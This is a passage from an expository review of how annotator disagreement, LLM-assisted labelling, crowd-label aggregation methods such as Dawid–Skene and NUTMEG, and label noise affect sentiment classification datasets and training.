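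Even with the better method, the best language model's predictions of how much raters would disagree correlated with actual disagreement at 0.27 for positive emotions and 0.44 for negative ones. DeBERTa, a small model trained on thousands of human labels, reached 0.34 and 0.53. Larger language models were generally better at predicting the majority label, but size helped less with predicting disagreement, and for negative emotions larger models tended to do worse. Models trained to reason on problems with one checkable answer also did worse than their ordinary counterparts on the most disputed texts.

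Much stronger models have come out since. The newer ones that Omar and colleagues tested gave only one label per text, so those results can't show whether models now predict the spread better.

Training on human answers may be the more reliable fix. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give a label, a reason and a confidence score. Part of its reward depended on how close the score was to the split among human raters. If 75% of raters called a comment positive and the model said "positive" with a confidence of 0.95, that part of the reward was 1 − 0.20, or 0.80. The researchers report that this brought the model's confidence closer to the human split without reducing its performance on the labels. The method still needs several human labels for every training text.

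### Do models disagree about the same texts as people?

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion about models. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and turned each study's method into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text contained negative campaigning. Thirteen models and the three researchers, all PhD students, answered independently from the same written instructions.

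In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding the oldest model. In the other seven, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. On the question closest to emotion labelling, about emotive rhetoric, the researchers' alpha was −0.02, which is no better than chance, so their labels gave no reliable standard for judging a model.

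The models also disagreed with each other more on the texts that divided the researchers. Disagreement among the models can be measured as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answer yes. This value is 0 when the models all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more reliable studies, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three researchers agreed and 0.250 on texts where they did not.

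This is compatible with the GoEmotions results. An average of 0.250 is about what two dissenting models out of 13 would produce, whereas a two-to-one split among three people gives 0.444. Some of those splits were probably one person's slip, which inflates the human figure, but the models still seem to have agreed more than the people did. The models can therefore help find disputed texts without showing how people would divide over them. Two group averages can also differ clearly even when the correlation across individual texts is weak.

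The two studies also measured model disagreement differently. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models, while Inoshita and colleagues compared repeated answers from one model, which may miss readings that another model would offer. Choosing between yes and no is also far easier than dividing probability among 28 labels.

Nakamura and colleagues argue that disagreement concentrated on the same texts points to ambiguity in the text or the instructions rather than model error. To test this, they rewrote one study's instructions and had everyone relabel its texts. The researchers' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with them reached 0.54 to 0.64. The researchers' improvement is weak evidence because they wrote the new rules and had already seen the texts, but the models' improvement is more convincing. Still, a text can also divide both people and models because some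 of each don't know a slang word.

The team also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the researchers less than the models did. A recent model may well follow long written instructions better than a crowd worker does. But the researchers whose labels served as the standard had also written the instructions, so the result may not apply to a short question about a tweet.

### Party names and other cues

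A model's errors can be correlated with particular words, just as workers' errors can. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) repeated an earlier experiment in which people judged 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos. Each statement appeared either without a party name or with one added, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." Four models labelled every version as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration.

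Adding the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely on average, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. The names of the centre-left and centre-right parties also shifted the models' labels, whereas only the Greens' and the Freedom Party's names had affected the human coders' labels.

The models' bias may also have been stronger than people's. In analyses that used the same method for both and allowed for differences between statements, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 46 percentage points for models and 22 for people. The estimate for models depends heavily on the statistical method, ranging from 14 to 46 points. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, so current models may behave differently.

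Using the party name is sometimes reasonable, because a "modern and objective" policy could mean almost anything and knowing who proposed it helps a reader guess what the writer meant. But if the task is to label the sentiment of the words, these errors are feature-dependent noise, and a classifier trained on the labels can learn the party's name as a shortcut. Asking the same model again will not expose the problem, since the Llama models gave almost identical labels across ten runs. Researchers can instead remove the names, or swap them, and check whether the labels change.

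### Crowd workers who use a model

Paid crowdworkers may use language models to write their answers. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave a five-minute survey about drones and privacy to about 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, all with approval rates above 98%. Judging mainly by copying and pasting, they suspected under 10% of the Prolific participants and over 80% of the Mechanical Turk participants of using a language model to write answers. They could not confirm individual cases, and the samples were small, but the difference between the platforms is too large to be due to chance.

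The researchers asked another group of 50 on Prolific not to use AI and detected no use among them. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to worse answers.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds, and 44 had noticed answers written by a model. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. Writing style can't reveal model use when workers only click a label such as "positive".

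Both studies are about written answers, so neither shows how many workers use a model to choose labels. Fewer may do so, because clicking a label is often easier than consulting a chatbot. Programs that operate a web browser for the worker remove that extra effort. Xu and Malkin found no participant using one in 2025, and the programs they tried themselves often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer.

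Majority labels can become less accurate when even a few workers copy their answers from the same language model. Suppose five workers each label 80% of texts correctly, with two equally common classes and independent errors. Their majority label is right 94% of the time. If two of them copy a model that is also 80% accurate, this falls to 90%. If three copy it, the majority label is always the model's, so it is right only 80% of the time. Average agreement between pairs of workers, however, rises from 68% to 78%, which makes the less accurate labels look more reliable.

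Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to detect workers who copy a language model's answers, using only labels. The researcher has a model label the same texts and groups them by its answer. Within the "negative" group, a worker's score is how often their label for a text matches a second worker's label for the same text, minus how often it matches the second worker's label for a different text in the group. A worker who copied the model has marked the whole group negative, so the two rates are equal on average and the score is about zero. Careful workers catch some of the same model errors, so their labels match more often on the same text and their scores are positive.

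The method proved robust in tests with simulated cheating, but it works best when the researcher's model resembles the one the workers used. It also can't recognise honest work on easy texts, because if every careful worker agrees with the model, they all score zero too.

### Combining people and models

When the texts are plain reviews and each needs a single gold label, a model may be able to do most of the labelling, and a human-labelled pilot can test this. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 texts with at least three labels each were often enough for their test, which they advise against using when alpha among the human annotators is below 0.2. The pilot should include slang, sarcasm and the names of people or parties, and some of the labels should come from readers who know the community.

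Several models can then label the remaining texts, and people can check those on which the models disagree. The models should come from different companies, because prompting one model to play several experts is a poor substitute. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found in preliminary tests that agreement depended more on the underlying model than on the expert role assigned in the prompt.

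He and colleagues used such disagreements to improve the labelling instructions for transcripts of tutoring sessions. Experts labelled disputed passages and explained their choices, and a language model rewrote the instructions accordingly. Models that followed the new version matched expert labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions that experts had spent six months refining. The new instructions may simply have suited models better, because experts can leave out what they all know. The result is still a good reason to ask people for explanations as well as labels.

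People should also check a random sample of the texts on which the models agree, since several models may make the same error when a text names a political party. The test set needs independent human labels, because a classifier tested on a model's labels will score higher if it has learned that model's bias.

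## Combining several workers' answers into training labels

Most classifiers need one label per training text, so researchers with five answers for a text have to reduce them to one, a step called aggregation. The usual method, majority vote, works well when the workers are about equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes. But it gives a careless worker's answer the same weight as a careful worker's, and it discards how close the vote was.

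### Votes and averages

Five workers reach a majority less often when they have more options to choose from. For the five-point scale in SemEval-2017, Rosenthal and colleagues accepted a label if at least three of the five workers chose it. Otherwise they converted the answers to numbers from −2 (strongly negative) to 2 (strongly positive), averaged them and rounded the result.

Averaging makes sense when workers differ only about strength. Answers of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 average 1.2, which "weakly positive" summarizes fairly. But two strongly negative answers, two strongly positive ones and one neutral average 0, so the tweet is labelled "neutral", which only one worker chose. "Thanks manager for putting me on the schedule for Sunday" could easily get such answers if half the workers miss the sarcasm, and a classifier would then learn that the tweet expresses no sentiment. Taking the median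 wouldn't help, because it is also neutral. It is better to send such a tweet to more workers, or to leave it out of a training set that allows only one label.

The organisers knew that averages tend towards the middle, so they rounded at ±0.4 and ±1.4 instead of ±0.5 and ±1.5. With exactly five workers, the change at ±1.4 has no effect. If no three workers agree, the most positive answers possible are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which average only 1.2. A tweet can therefore get a strong label (2 or −2) only if at least three workers choose it. In the English test set, only 308 of the 12,379 labels for sentiment towards a topic are strong, though this may also be partly because workers were reluctant to choose the extremes.

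### Weighting workers by their errors

Suppose three workers label a review, and positive and negative reviews are equally common. One worker, who is right 90% of the time, answers "positive". The other two, who are each right 60% of the time, answer "negative", so majority vote gives "negative".

Bayes' rule gives a different result. If the review is positive, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If it is negative, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The probability that the review is positive is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 0.80. The reliable worker's answer changes the odds by a factor of 9 and each of the others by a factor of only 1.5, so it would take six of the less reliable workers to outweigh the reliable one.

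Researchers don't normally know how accurate each worker is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. They were studying mistakes in patients' medical records, but their method has since become a standard way to combine crowd workers' labels.

The Dawid–Skene model describes each worker by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each answer for each true class. This one belongs to an invented worker who overlooks complaints:

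| True class | Answers "positive" | Answers "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Negative | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A "negative" answer from this worker multiplies the odds of a negative review by 10, while a "positive" answer multiplies the odds of a positive review by less than 2. A single accuracy figure of about 73% would hide this difference. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, also consider a worker who answers at random but favours one class. The two rows of that worker's matrix are identical, so the answers have no effect on the label.

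Let *p*ₖ be the share of texts in class *k*, and let π⁽ʲ⁾ₖₗ be the probability that worker *j* answers *l* when the true class is *k*. If worker *j* gave text *i* the answer *l*ᵢⱼ, then

P(*y*ᵢ = *k* | answers) ∝ *p*ₖ ∏ⱼ π⁽ʲ⁾ₖ,ₗᵢⱼ

where the product runs over the workers who labelled the text. Dividing by the sum over all classes makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The class shares can strongly affect the model's estimates. In a worked example by Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators choose a category that covers 20% of items, and a more accurate third annotator chooses the one that covers the other 80%. The model gives the third annotator's answer a probability of 0.89, compared with 0.66 if the two categories were equally common.

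The labels depend on the confusion matrices and the matrices depend on the labels, so the program estimates them in turn:

1. Give every text its majority label, breaking ties at random.
2. Treat those labels as correct, and count each worker's answers to fill in the confusion matrices. Count the labels to get the class shares.
3. Use the formula to recalculate the probability of each class for each text.
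4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

From the second round on, a review that is positive with probability 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a positive review and 0.2 of a negative one. If a worker's texts add up to 50 negative reviews, and the texts the worker labelled "negative" contribute 45 of that total, the matching entry in the matrix is 0.9. This alternation is an example of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with unknown quantities.

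Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, tested a version of the Dawid-Skene method that assigns each text to its single most likely class after every round. On 4,968 texts with positive or negative labels from up to five workers, it was 90.6% accurate, against 90.9% for the original, and needed 4 rounds instead of 26. Both finished in about four seconds, so speed is rarely a reason to choose between them at this size. The number of workers affected accuracy more than the choice of version did. The fast version's accuracy rose from 85.6% with two workers per text to 90.7% with five. It was more accurate than majority vote on most of the study's seven datasets but slightly less accurate on one.

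### When workers share a mistake

Dawid–Skene assumes that each text has one correct label and that workers err independently given that label. It also assumes that a worker has the same error rates for every text in a class, which makes each worker's errors class-conditional noise. An ambiguous text may have no single correct label, and slang and sarcasm violate the other two assumptions.

This method can fail badly on the 1,000 invented headphone reviews, where 100 of the 500 positive reviews use "sick" as praise. Suppose five workers label every review, only one of them knows the slang, and nobody makes any other mistakes. Majority vote marks the 100 slang reviews as negative, so the program starts with 600 negative reviews. Measured against those labels, the four workers who misread the slang look perfect, and the one who understood it appears to have mislabeled 100 of the 600 negative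 reviews. The program therefore gives the best worker less weight and assigns the wrong label to all 100 slang reviews with near certainty. It uses only the workers' answers, so it can't detect that this worker's apparent errors all involve a single word.

Shared mistakes also make the probabilities too high. If five workers who are each 80% accurate all answer "positive", the model gives a probability of 0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵), or about 0.999. But if all five answers depend on whether people recognise the same nickname, they may contain no more information than one answer, in which case the probability should be 0.80.

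This complicates Passonneau and Carpenter's best evidence for the model. They asked Mechanical Turk workers which dictionary sense of a word each sentence used, and collected up to 25 answers per sentence for 45 words. Agreement among trained annotators, measured by alpha, was below 0.50 for 20 of those words. Yet for 42 of the 45 words, the model gave 80% of its labels a probability above 0.99. Passonneau and Carpenter conclude that low agreement need not mean poor labels.

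Twenty-five weak answers can add up to strong evidence if the workers' mistakes are independent. But the researchers point out that annotators tend to make the same mistakes on hard items, which would inflate the probabilities. They also had no known correct answers to check the probabilities against. Each finished crowd label cost 33 cents, compared with 70 cents for a label from the trained students.

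### Dropping disputed texts or keeping the split

Researchers who don't want to force a disputed text into one class can leave it out of training or keep the workers' split as a soft label. A classifier usually learns from a soft label by minimising the cross-entropy

*L* = −Σₖ *q*ₖ log *p*ₖ

where *q*ₖ is the share of workers who chose class *k* and *p*ₖ is the classifier's probability for it. The loss is lowest when the two match. Suppose the classifier currently gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 for "Well, they're headphones", which 70% of workers call negative. Training on the majority label would push that figure towards 1, whereas training on the soft label would pull it back towards 0.7.

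With this loss, training on a soft label is equivalent to training on one equally weighted copy of the text for each worker's answer, so a careless answer counts as much as a careful one.

Dawid–Skene estimates the probability that a label is the correct one, while a soft label records the share of workers who chose it. If 25 workers who are each 80% accurate split 15 to 10 over a tweet, the soft label for the majority answer is 0.60, but Dawid–Skene gives that answer a probability of 0.999 because it treats the other ten answers as mistakes. A researcher who wants to preserve ambiguity should not use Dawid–Skene's probabilities as soft labels.

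Jamison and Gurevych (2015), in *Noise or additional information*, compared filtering and soft labels with ordinary aggregation on five tasks. They filtered by calculating Krippendorff's alpha for each item and dropping the most disputed items from the training set but not the test set. The scores below are correlations for biased language and sadness, and F1 for the other tasks.

| Task | Majority or average label | Disputed items dropped | Soft labels |
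|---|---|---|---|
| Biased language in political blogs | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.223 |
| Checking word stems | 0.797 | 0.796 | 0.766 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.513 | 0.543 | 0.499 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.789 |
| Sadness in news headlines | 0.446 | 0.453 | 0.450 |

Filtering produced a statistically significant gain on four of the five tasks, though for biased language only on the most disputed test items, where the correlation rose from 0.144 to 0.210. Soft labels gave no systematic benefit, scoring below the ordinary labels on four tasks and barely above them on the fifth.

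None of the tasks was ordinary sentiment classification. Rating sadness came closest, but that dataset had only 100 headlines, with ten ratings each. Filtering raised the correlation on the 20 most disputed headlines from 0.115 to 0.265, but a correlation calculated from so few headlines is very unstable. With a stricter cutoff, the overall correlation for sadness fell to 0.326 because too few headlines remained for training.

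The classifiers were also old, mostly support vector machines with simple features. A neural network might make better use of soft labels because it can learn which kinds of wording divide people. The later neural experiments described below don't settle this, since they don't compare soft labels with majority labels on the same sentiment data, but they give some reason to doubt that keeping every raw answer is best.

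### Modelling each worker

A majority label can poorly reflect what individual workers think. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) examined 14,071 texts that 1,481 people had labelled for sentiment. About a third of the annotators had very low agreement with the majority label. Average agreement with the majority (kappa) was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

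Some of the low scores are probably due to chance, because the average annotator supplied only 40 labels, and others may come from careless work. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge this. Whatever the cause, they urge researchers to publish each annotator's answers so that others can choose how to combine them.

Researchers can train one network on the workers' individual answers, with a separate output for each worker. The outputs share the part of the network that processes the text, and each learns only from the texts its worker labelled. Averaging the outputs estimates how the workers would divide on a text, and taking a vote among them gives a single label.

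Hagerer, Szabo and colleagues, in *End-to-End Annotator Bias Approximation on Crowdsourced Single-Label Sentiment Analysis*, instead built Dawid–Skene's confusion matrices into a neural network. The network estimates the probability of each true class from the text, and a matrix for each worker converts those probabilities into a prediction of that worker's answer:

P(worker *j* answers *l* | text) = Σₖ P(true class is *k* | text) π⁽ʲ⁾ₖₗ

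This allows the method to work when each text has only one label. Ordinary Dawid–Skene can't help there, because a single label is always the majority label, so every worker looks perfect from the start. The neural version can compare workers through similar texts. If one worker marks as negative the kind of sentence that others mark as positive, that worker's matrix can account for the difference.

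The team tested a plain network and two versions with matrices, which used slightly different training losses.

| Dataset | Labels per text | Plain network's accuracy | Accuracy with matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews with the reviewers' own ratings | 1 | 88.9% | 89.4% and 89.7% |
| Sentences about organic food | 1 | 45.8% | 47.8% and 50.5% |
| News headlines | 10 | 56% | 63% and 66% |

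The gains were largest where the labels were least reliable. But the networks with matrices started as copies of the best plain network and then trained further, which may explain part of the improvement. The hotel test also used only two matrices, one for male reviewers and one for female reviewers.

The headlines are from the same small collection that Jamison and Gurevych used, with ratings of how positive or negative they were. A plain network trained on Dawid–Skene labels was 54% accurate, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. The test set had only 100 samples, probably ten headlines with ten labels each, so the difference is just two answers and isn't evidence that Dawid–Skene made the labels worse.

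Giving each worker a separate output or matrix doesn't remove that worker's mistakes. Some noise-tolerant training methods treat a label as suspect when it is hard for the network to learn, but a minority opinion can be hard to learn too. Jinadu and Ding (2023), in *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, combined such a method with separate outputs for the GoEmotions raters. Of the labels that were easy to learn, 52.8% matched the majority, compared with 48.7% of the hard ones. With so small a difference, difficulty alone is a poor way to tell a minority opinion from a majority one, let alone from a mistake. Jinadu and Ding added a setting that controls how strongly the method replaces suspect labels with the network's predictions, but the researcher still has to decide how much disagreement to keep.

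### Keeping group differences while removing poor work

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tried to separate disagreement from carelessness by using information about the workers' backgrounds. Their statistical model, NUTMEG, gives each text one true label per group of workers, rather than one for everybody. In the model, workers give their group's label when they are paying attention and otherwise choose according to a personal habit, such as usually clicking "positive". NUTMEG estimates the group labels, the habits and each worker's competence, which is the probability that the worker is paying attention.

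If most older workers mark a tweet as negative, most younger ones mark it as positive, and the same pattern recurs in many other tweets, the program NUTMEG can keep both labels. But if one younger worker keeps contradicting both groups, NUTMEG lowers that worker's estimated competence.

Ivey and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 150 workers, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 texts. As the groups disagreed about more texts, Dawid–Skene and other methods that assume a single true label recovered fewer of the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of the workers' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one true label per text. But they generated the data with the same assumptions that NUTMEG makes, so the test shows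 how well the method can work under favourable conditions.

Each text needs many more labels when the minority group is a small share of the workers. When the minority made up 30% of workers, five labels per text were enough for 92% accuracy on its labels. When it made up 10%, even 15 were too few. At that share, random assignment would leave about 59% of texts with no minority worker among their first five. Recruiting a balanced pool of workers is therefore cheaper than buying more labels.

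Results on real data were mixed. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a neural language model, on labels for politeness and offensiveness, then measured how closely its predictions matched the spread of answers in each group. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave a closer match than training on majority labels, MACE's labels or the raw answers, but for offensiveness there were no significant differences.

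The politeness result fits Jamison and Gurevych's finding that raw disagreement doesn't automatically help. Even training on majority votes often predicted how people divide better than training on the raw answers did. However, the network for raw answers had a separate output for each training worker, and different people had labelled the test texts. The comparison did not test ordinary soft labels, and neither task was sentiment classification.

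NUTMEG's users also have to decide whose reading a dataset should record. If Indian workers read "sick" as a complaint and American workers read it as praise, the program can keep a separate label for each group. This helps a company that wants to know how Indian readers would take a review, but if the aim is to record what an American reviewer meant, keeping the Indian workers' label preserves an error. A careful worker who often disagrees with others in the same group, such as people of the same age or gender, will also look incompetent.

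### Predicting disagreement about sarcasm and irony

The shared task described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* gives a broader comparison of methods that learn from disagreement. Two of its four datasets, the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus and MultiPICo, are relevant to sentiment. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus has ratings from 1 to 6. MultiPICo has 18,778 pairs of posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages. Crowd workers, usually about five per pair, marked whether the reply was ironic.

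Teams could predict the distribution of answers for each text, each annotator's answer, or both. The organisers scored the predicted distributions for irony by Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If 60% of annotators saw irony and a system predicted 80%, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.4. For sarcasm they used the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. If every annotator chose 2 and the system predicted 4, the distance is 2.

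For individual answers, the irony score is the share of wrong predictions. The sarcasm score is the average error divided by the length of the scale, so 0.2 means an average error of one point. Lower is better for all four measures. The "most frequent" baseline predicts the most common distribution or answer in the training data for every text.

| System | Sarcasm: distribution | Irony: distribution | Sarcasm: individuals | Irony: individuals |
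|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 0.156 | 0.289 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 0.172 | 0.300 |
| McMaster | 0.803 | 0.439 | 0.213 | 0.311 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.228 | 0.319 |
| PromotionGo | Not entered | 0.428 | Not entered | Not entered |
| Most frequent | 1.170 | 0.518 | 0.239 | 0.316 |
| Random | 1.543 | 0.687 | 0.352 | 0.499 |

Opt-ICL scored best on all four measures, though its leads over DeMeVa on sarcasm distributions and over PromotionGo on irony distributions were not statistically significant. Its gains over the baseline were clear for sarcasm but modest for irony. Its estimates of the share of workers who saw irony were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. When predicting individuals' answers about irony, Opt-ICL was the only system significantly better than always giving the most common answer.

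As with GoEmotions, each text has so few labels that even a perfect prediction would not score zero. If 70% of all workers would call a reply ironic, a system that predicted exactly 70% would have an average distance of about 0.35 from the answers of five random workers. For a reply that 90% would call ironic, the average distance would be 0.24. The winner's 0.422 may therefore be closer to the practical limit than it looks.

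Sorensen and Choi (2025) built the winning system, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, by training a 12-billion-parameter language model on more than 40 other datasets in which people's answers vary, then on the competition data. To predict a worker's answer, they included in the prompt as many of that worker's earlier ratings as would fit, on average about 16 for irony and 29 for sarcasm. To estimate the distribution of answers for a text, they averaged the predictions for everyone who had labelled it.

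They also removed parts of the system to see what mattered. With only one earlier rating in the prompt, the error on individuals' sarcasm ratings rose from 0.156 to 0.185. Removing the workers' age and gender did not change it. For irony, the error rate rose from 28.9% to 30.5% with one earlier rating and to 29.5% without demographic information. Workers' earlier answers were evidently more useful than their demographic information. Training on the competition data mattered at least as much. Without it, the errors were 0.191 for sarcasm and 31.6% for irony, and the irony result was no better than the baseline.

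A system can predict a distribution well without modelling individual workers. PromotionGo, which used no information about the workers, tied for first place on irony distributions. It trained several copies of a multilingual network to minimise the Manhattan distance directly, added reworded and translated examples, and averaged the copies' predictions.

All the workers in the test sets had also labelled training texts, so the competition rewarded systems for learning particular workers' habits. A researcher who wants to predict how a new group of readers would split over a tweet has no earlier ratings from them, so an approach like PromotionGo's may be more practical. It would need to be tested on answers from workers who did not label the training data.

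## How wrong labels affect training and test scores

Some labels will be wrong however researchers combine workers' answers. How much harm they do depends mostly on whether the errors follow a pattern in the texts and whether the test labels contain the same pattern.

### Equal and one-sided flips

Suppose 70% of the reviews that read "These headphones are something else" are truly positive, and let *q* stand for that 0.70. If workers flip every label with the same probability ρ, the share of those reviews with a positive label becomes

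*q̃* = (1 − ρ)*q* + ρ(1 − *q*) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*q*

With ρ at 0.2, a true probability of 0.70 appears as 0.62. A true probability of 0.50 stays the same. As long as ρ is below 0.5, all other probabilities move towards 0.50 without crossing it, so the rule "answer positive when the probability is above 0.5" gives the same answers with noisy labels as with correct ones. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) proves that, with this kind of noise, a training method that approaches the best possible accuracy on noisy labels as the data grow also approaches the best possible accuracy on correct labels.

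The rule is harder to find, though, because 0.62 is closer to an even split than 0.70 is. The number of labels needed to tell whether a share *q̃* is above or below 0.5 grows roughly as *q̃*(1 − *q̃*)/(*q̃* − 0.5)². By that measure, finding the rule takes about three times as many labels when 20% of them are flipped. Flipping 40% turns 0.70 into 0.54, and finding the rule then takes about 30 times as many.

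One-sided errors move the cut-off itself. If workers mark 30% of negative reviews as positive and never make the opposite mistake, then

*q̃* = *q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.7*q*

A recorded probability of 0.50 that a review is positive now corresponds to a true probability of about 0.29. A review that is 65% likely to be negative has a recorded probability of 0.545, so the classifier labels it positive, and more data will only reinforce this error. Researchers who know the error rate can fix this by raising the cut-off to 0.65, the recorded probability for a review that is equally likely to be positive or negative.

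Clear texts are still classified correctly under one-sided noise, even without that fix. A complaint with a true probability of 0.02 of being positive appears as 0.31, which is still below 0.50. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this for class-conditional noise. If a perfect classifier exists, and the most common recorded label for each class is still the correct one, then the perfect classifier also scores highest on the noisy labels. Sentiment data only partly meet the first condition, because nobody can classify an ambiguous text perfectly.

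### When the error rate depends on the text

For feature-dependent noise, the same formula needs separate error rates for each kind of text *x*:

*q̃*(*x*) = *a*(*x*) + (1 − *a*(*x*) − *b*(*x*))*q*(*x*)

Here *a*(*x*) is the share of negative texts of that kind that workers mark positive, and *b*(*x*) is the share of positive ones that they mark negative. For the "sick" headphone reviews, *q* is 1 and *b* is 0.8, so a true probability of 1 appears as 0.20. The other reviews are unaffected. No single cut-off corrects this, because a cut-off below 0.20 would label the "sick" reviews correctly but would also label many real complaints positive.

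Researchers can't detect this problem from the labels alone. The share of reviews containing "sick" that are labeled positive would also be 0.20 if only a fifth of them were positive and every label were right. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need information from outside the dataset, such as correct labels for a sample of the texts. Feature-dependent noise therefore has no general remedy.

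Feature-dependent noise doesn't always change the best rule. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, call noise "class-preserving" if it leaves the most likely label for every input unchanged. If workers misread only 40% of the "sick" reviews, 60% would still have the correct label, and a classifier with enough data would learn that the word is praise.

### From common patterns to memorised labels

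These formulas describe what happens with unlimited data. On a limited training set, a large network can fit every label, including the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with eight points in two classes, where each label has a one-in-four chance of being wrong. Suppose the training set has one label for each point, and two of the eight are wrong. A classifier that fits all eight labels classifies only 75% of the points correctly. If each point instead has four labels, one of them wrong, no classifier can match more than 75% of the labels, and one that matches 75% classifies every point correctly.

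Real labeling errors aren't spread evenly across examples. If each of an example's four labels independently has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, their majority is right about 84% of the time, counting a tie as half. Labeling each example several times still helps, because the classifier can't fit each wrong label separately.

Networks tend to learn patterns shared by many texts before they memorise exceptions. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an older pretrained language model, on news articles after replacing 40% of the topic labels at random. BERT's accuracy on correctly labelled test articles rose, then fell sharply as it memorised the wrong labels.

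The usual precaution is early stopping. Researchers hold back some labelled texts, measure accuracy on them after each pass through the training data, and keep the version of the model that scores best. Toner and Storkey found that, on standard image datasets, noisy held-back labels worked nearly as well as clean ones for this purpose, even for some kinds of noise not covered by their theoretical guarantees.

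Early stopping can't help when the error is a common pattern, like the misreading of "sick". Zhu and colleagues found a similar weakness with news headlines in Hausa, which a program had labelled using word lists, such as the names of African countries for the topic "Africa". About half of these labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with correct labels. On the English news articles, BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10% with 70% of the labels wrong. With four topics, the correct label was still the most common one for articles on each topic. The Hausa training set had only 2,045 texts, compared with 108,000 in English, which probably explains part of the difference.

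*AlleNoise* allows a fairer comparison of real and artificial errors, because both occur at a rate of 15% in the same half a million product titles. The real errors were products listed in the wrong category of an online marketplace.

| Training labels | Accuracy on correct test labels |
|---|---|
| All correct | 74.9% |
| 15% random errors | 72.0% |
| 15% errors between categories that a classifier confuses | 70.8% |
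| 15% real errors | 63.7% |

Classifiers trained on the real errors also repeated them on titles held out of training, giving up to 70% of the mislabelled titles the same wrong category. Classifiers trained on random errors almost never did this. At a 15% error rate, repeating 70% of the errors adds about 10.5 percentage points of mistakes, which is close to the whole drop in score from 74.9% to 63.7%. The task has over 5,000 categories, so the size of the effect may be very different for sentiment.

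More recent experiments with language models have mostly used artificial errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) randomly flipped the labels of Yelp reviews and trained three models to answer "positive" or "negative".

| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
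| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Most of the drop in scores came when 40% of the labels were flipped, as expected, because training needs many more labels when the share of wrong ones is close to half. Llama 2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, so these scores probably vary by at least about a point between training runs. All three models are small and old by current standards.

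Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random label errors with more realistic ones. They trained ModernBERT on 2,818 short messages for tasks such as routing support requests, judging urgency and classifying sentiment. With correct labels, it was 86.9% accurate. Making 10% of the labels wrong at random had no detectable effect, and making 20% wrong lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when the wrong 20% were instead changed to the answer that earlier models had most often confused with the right one.

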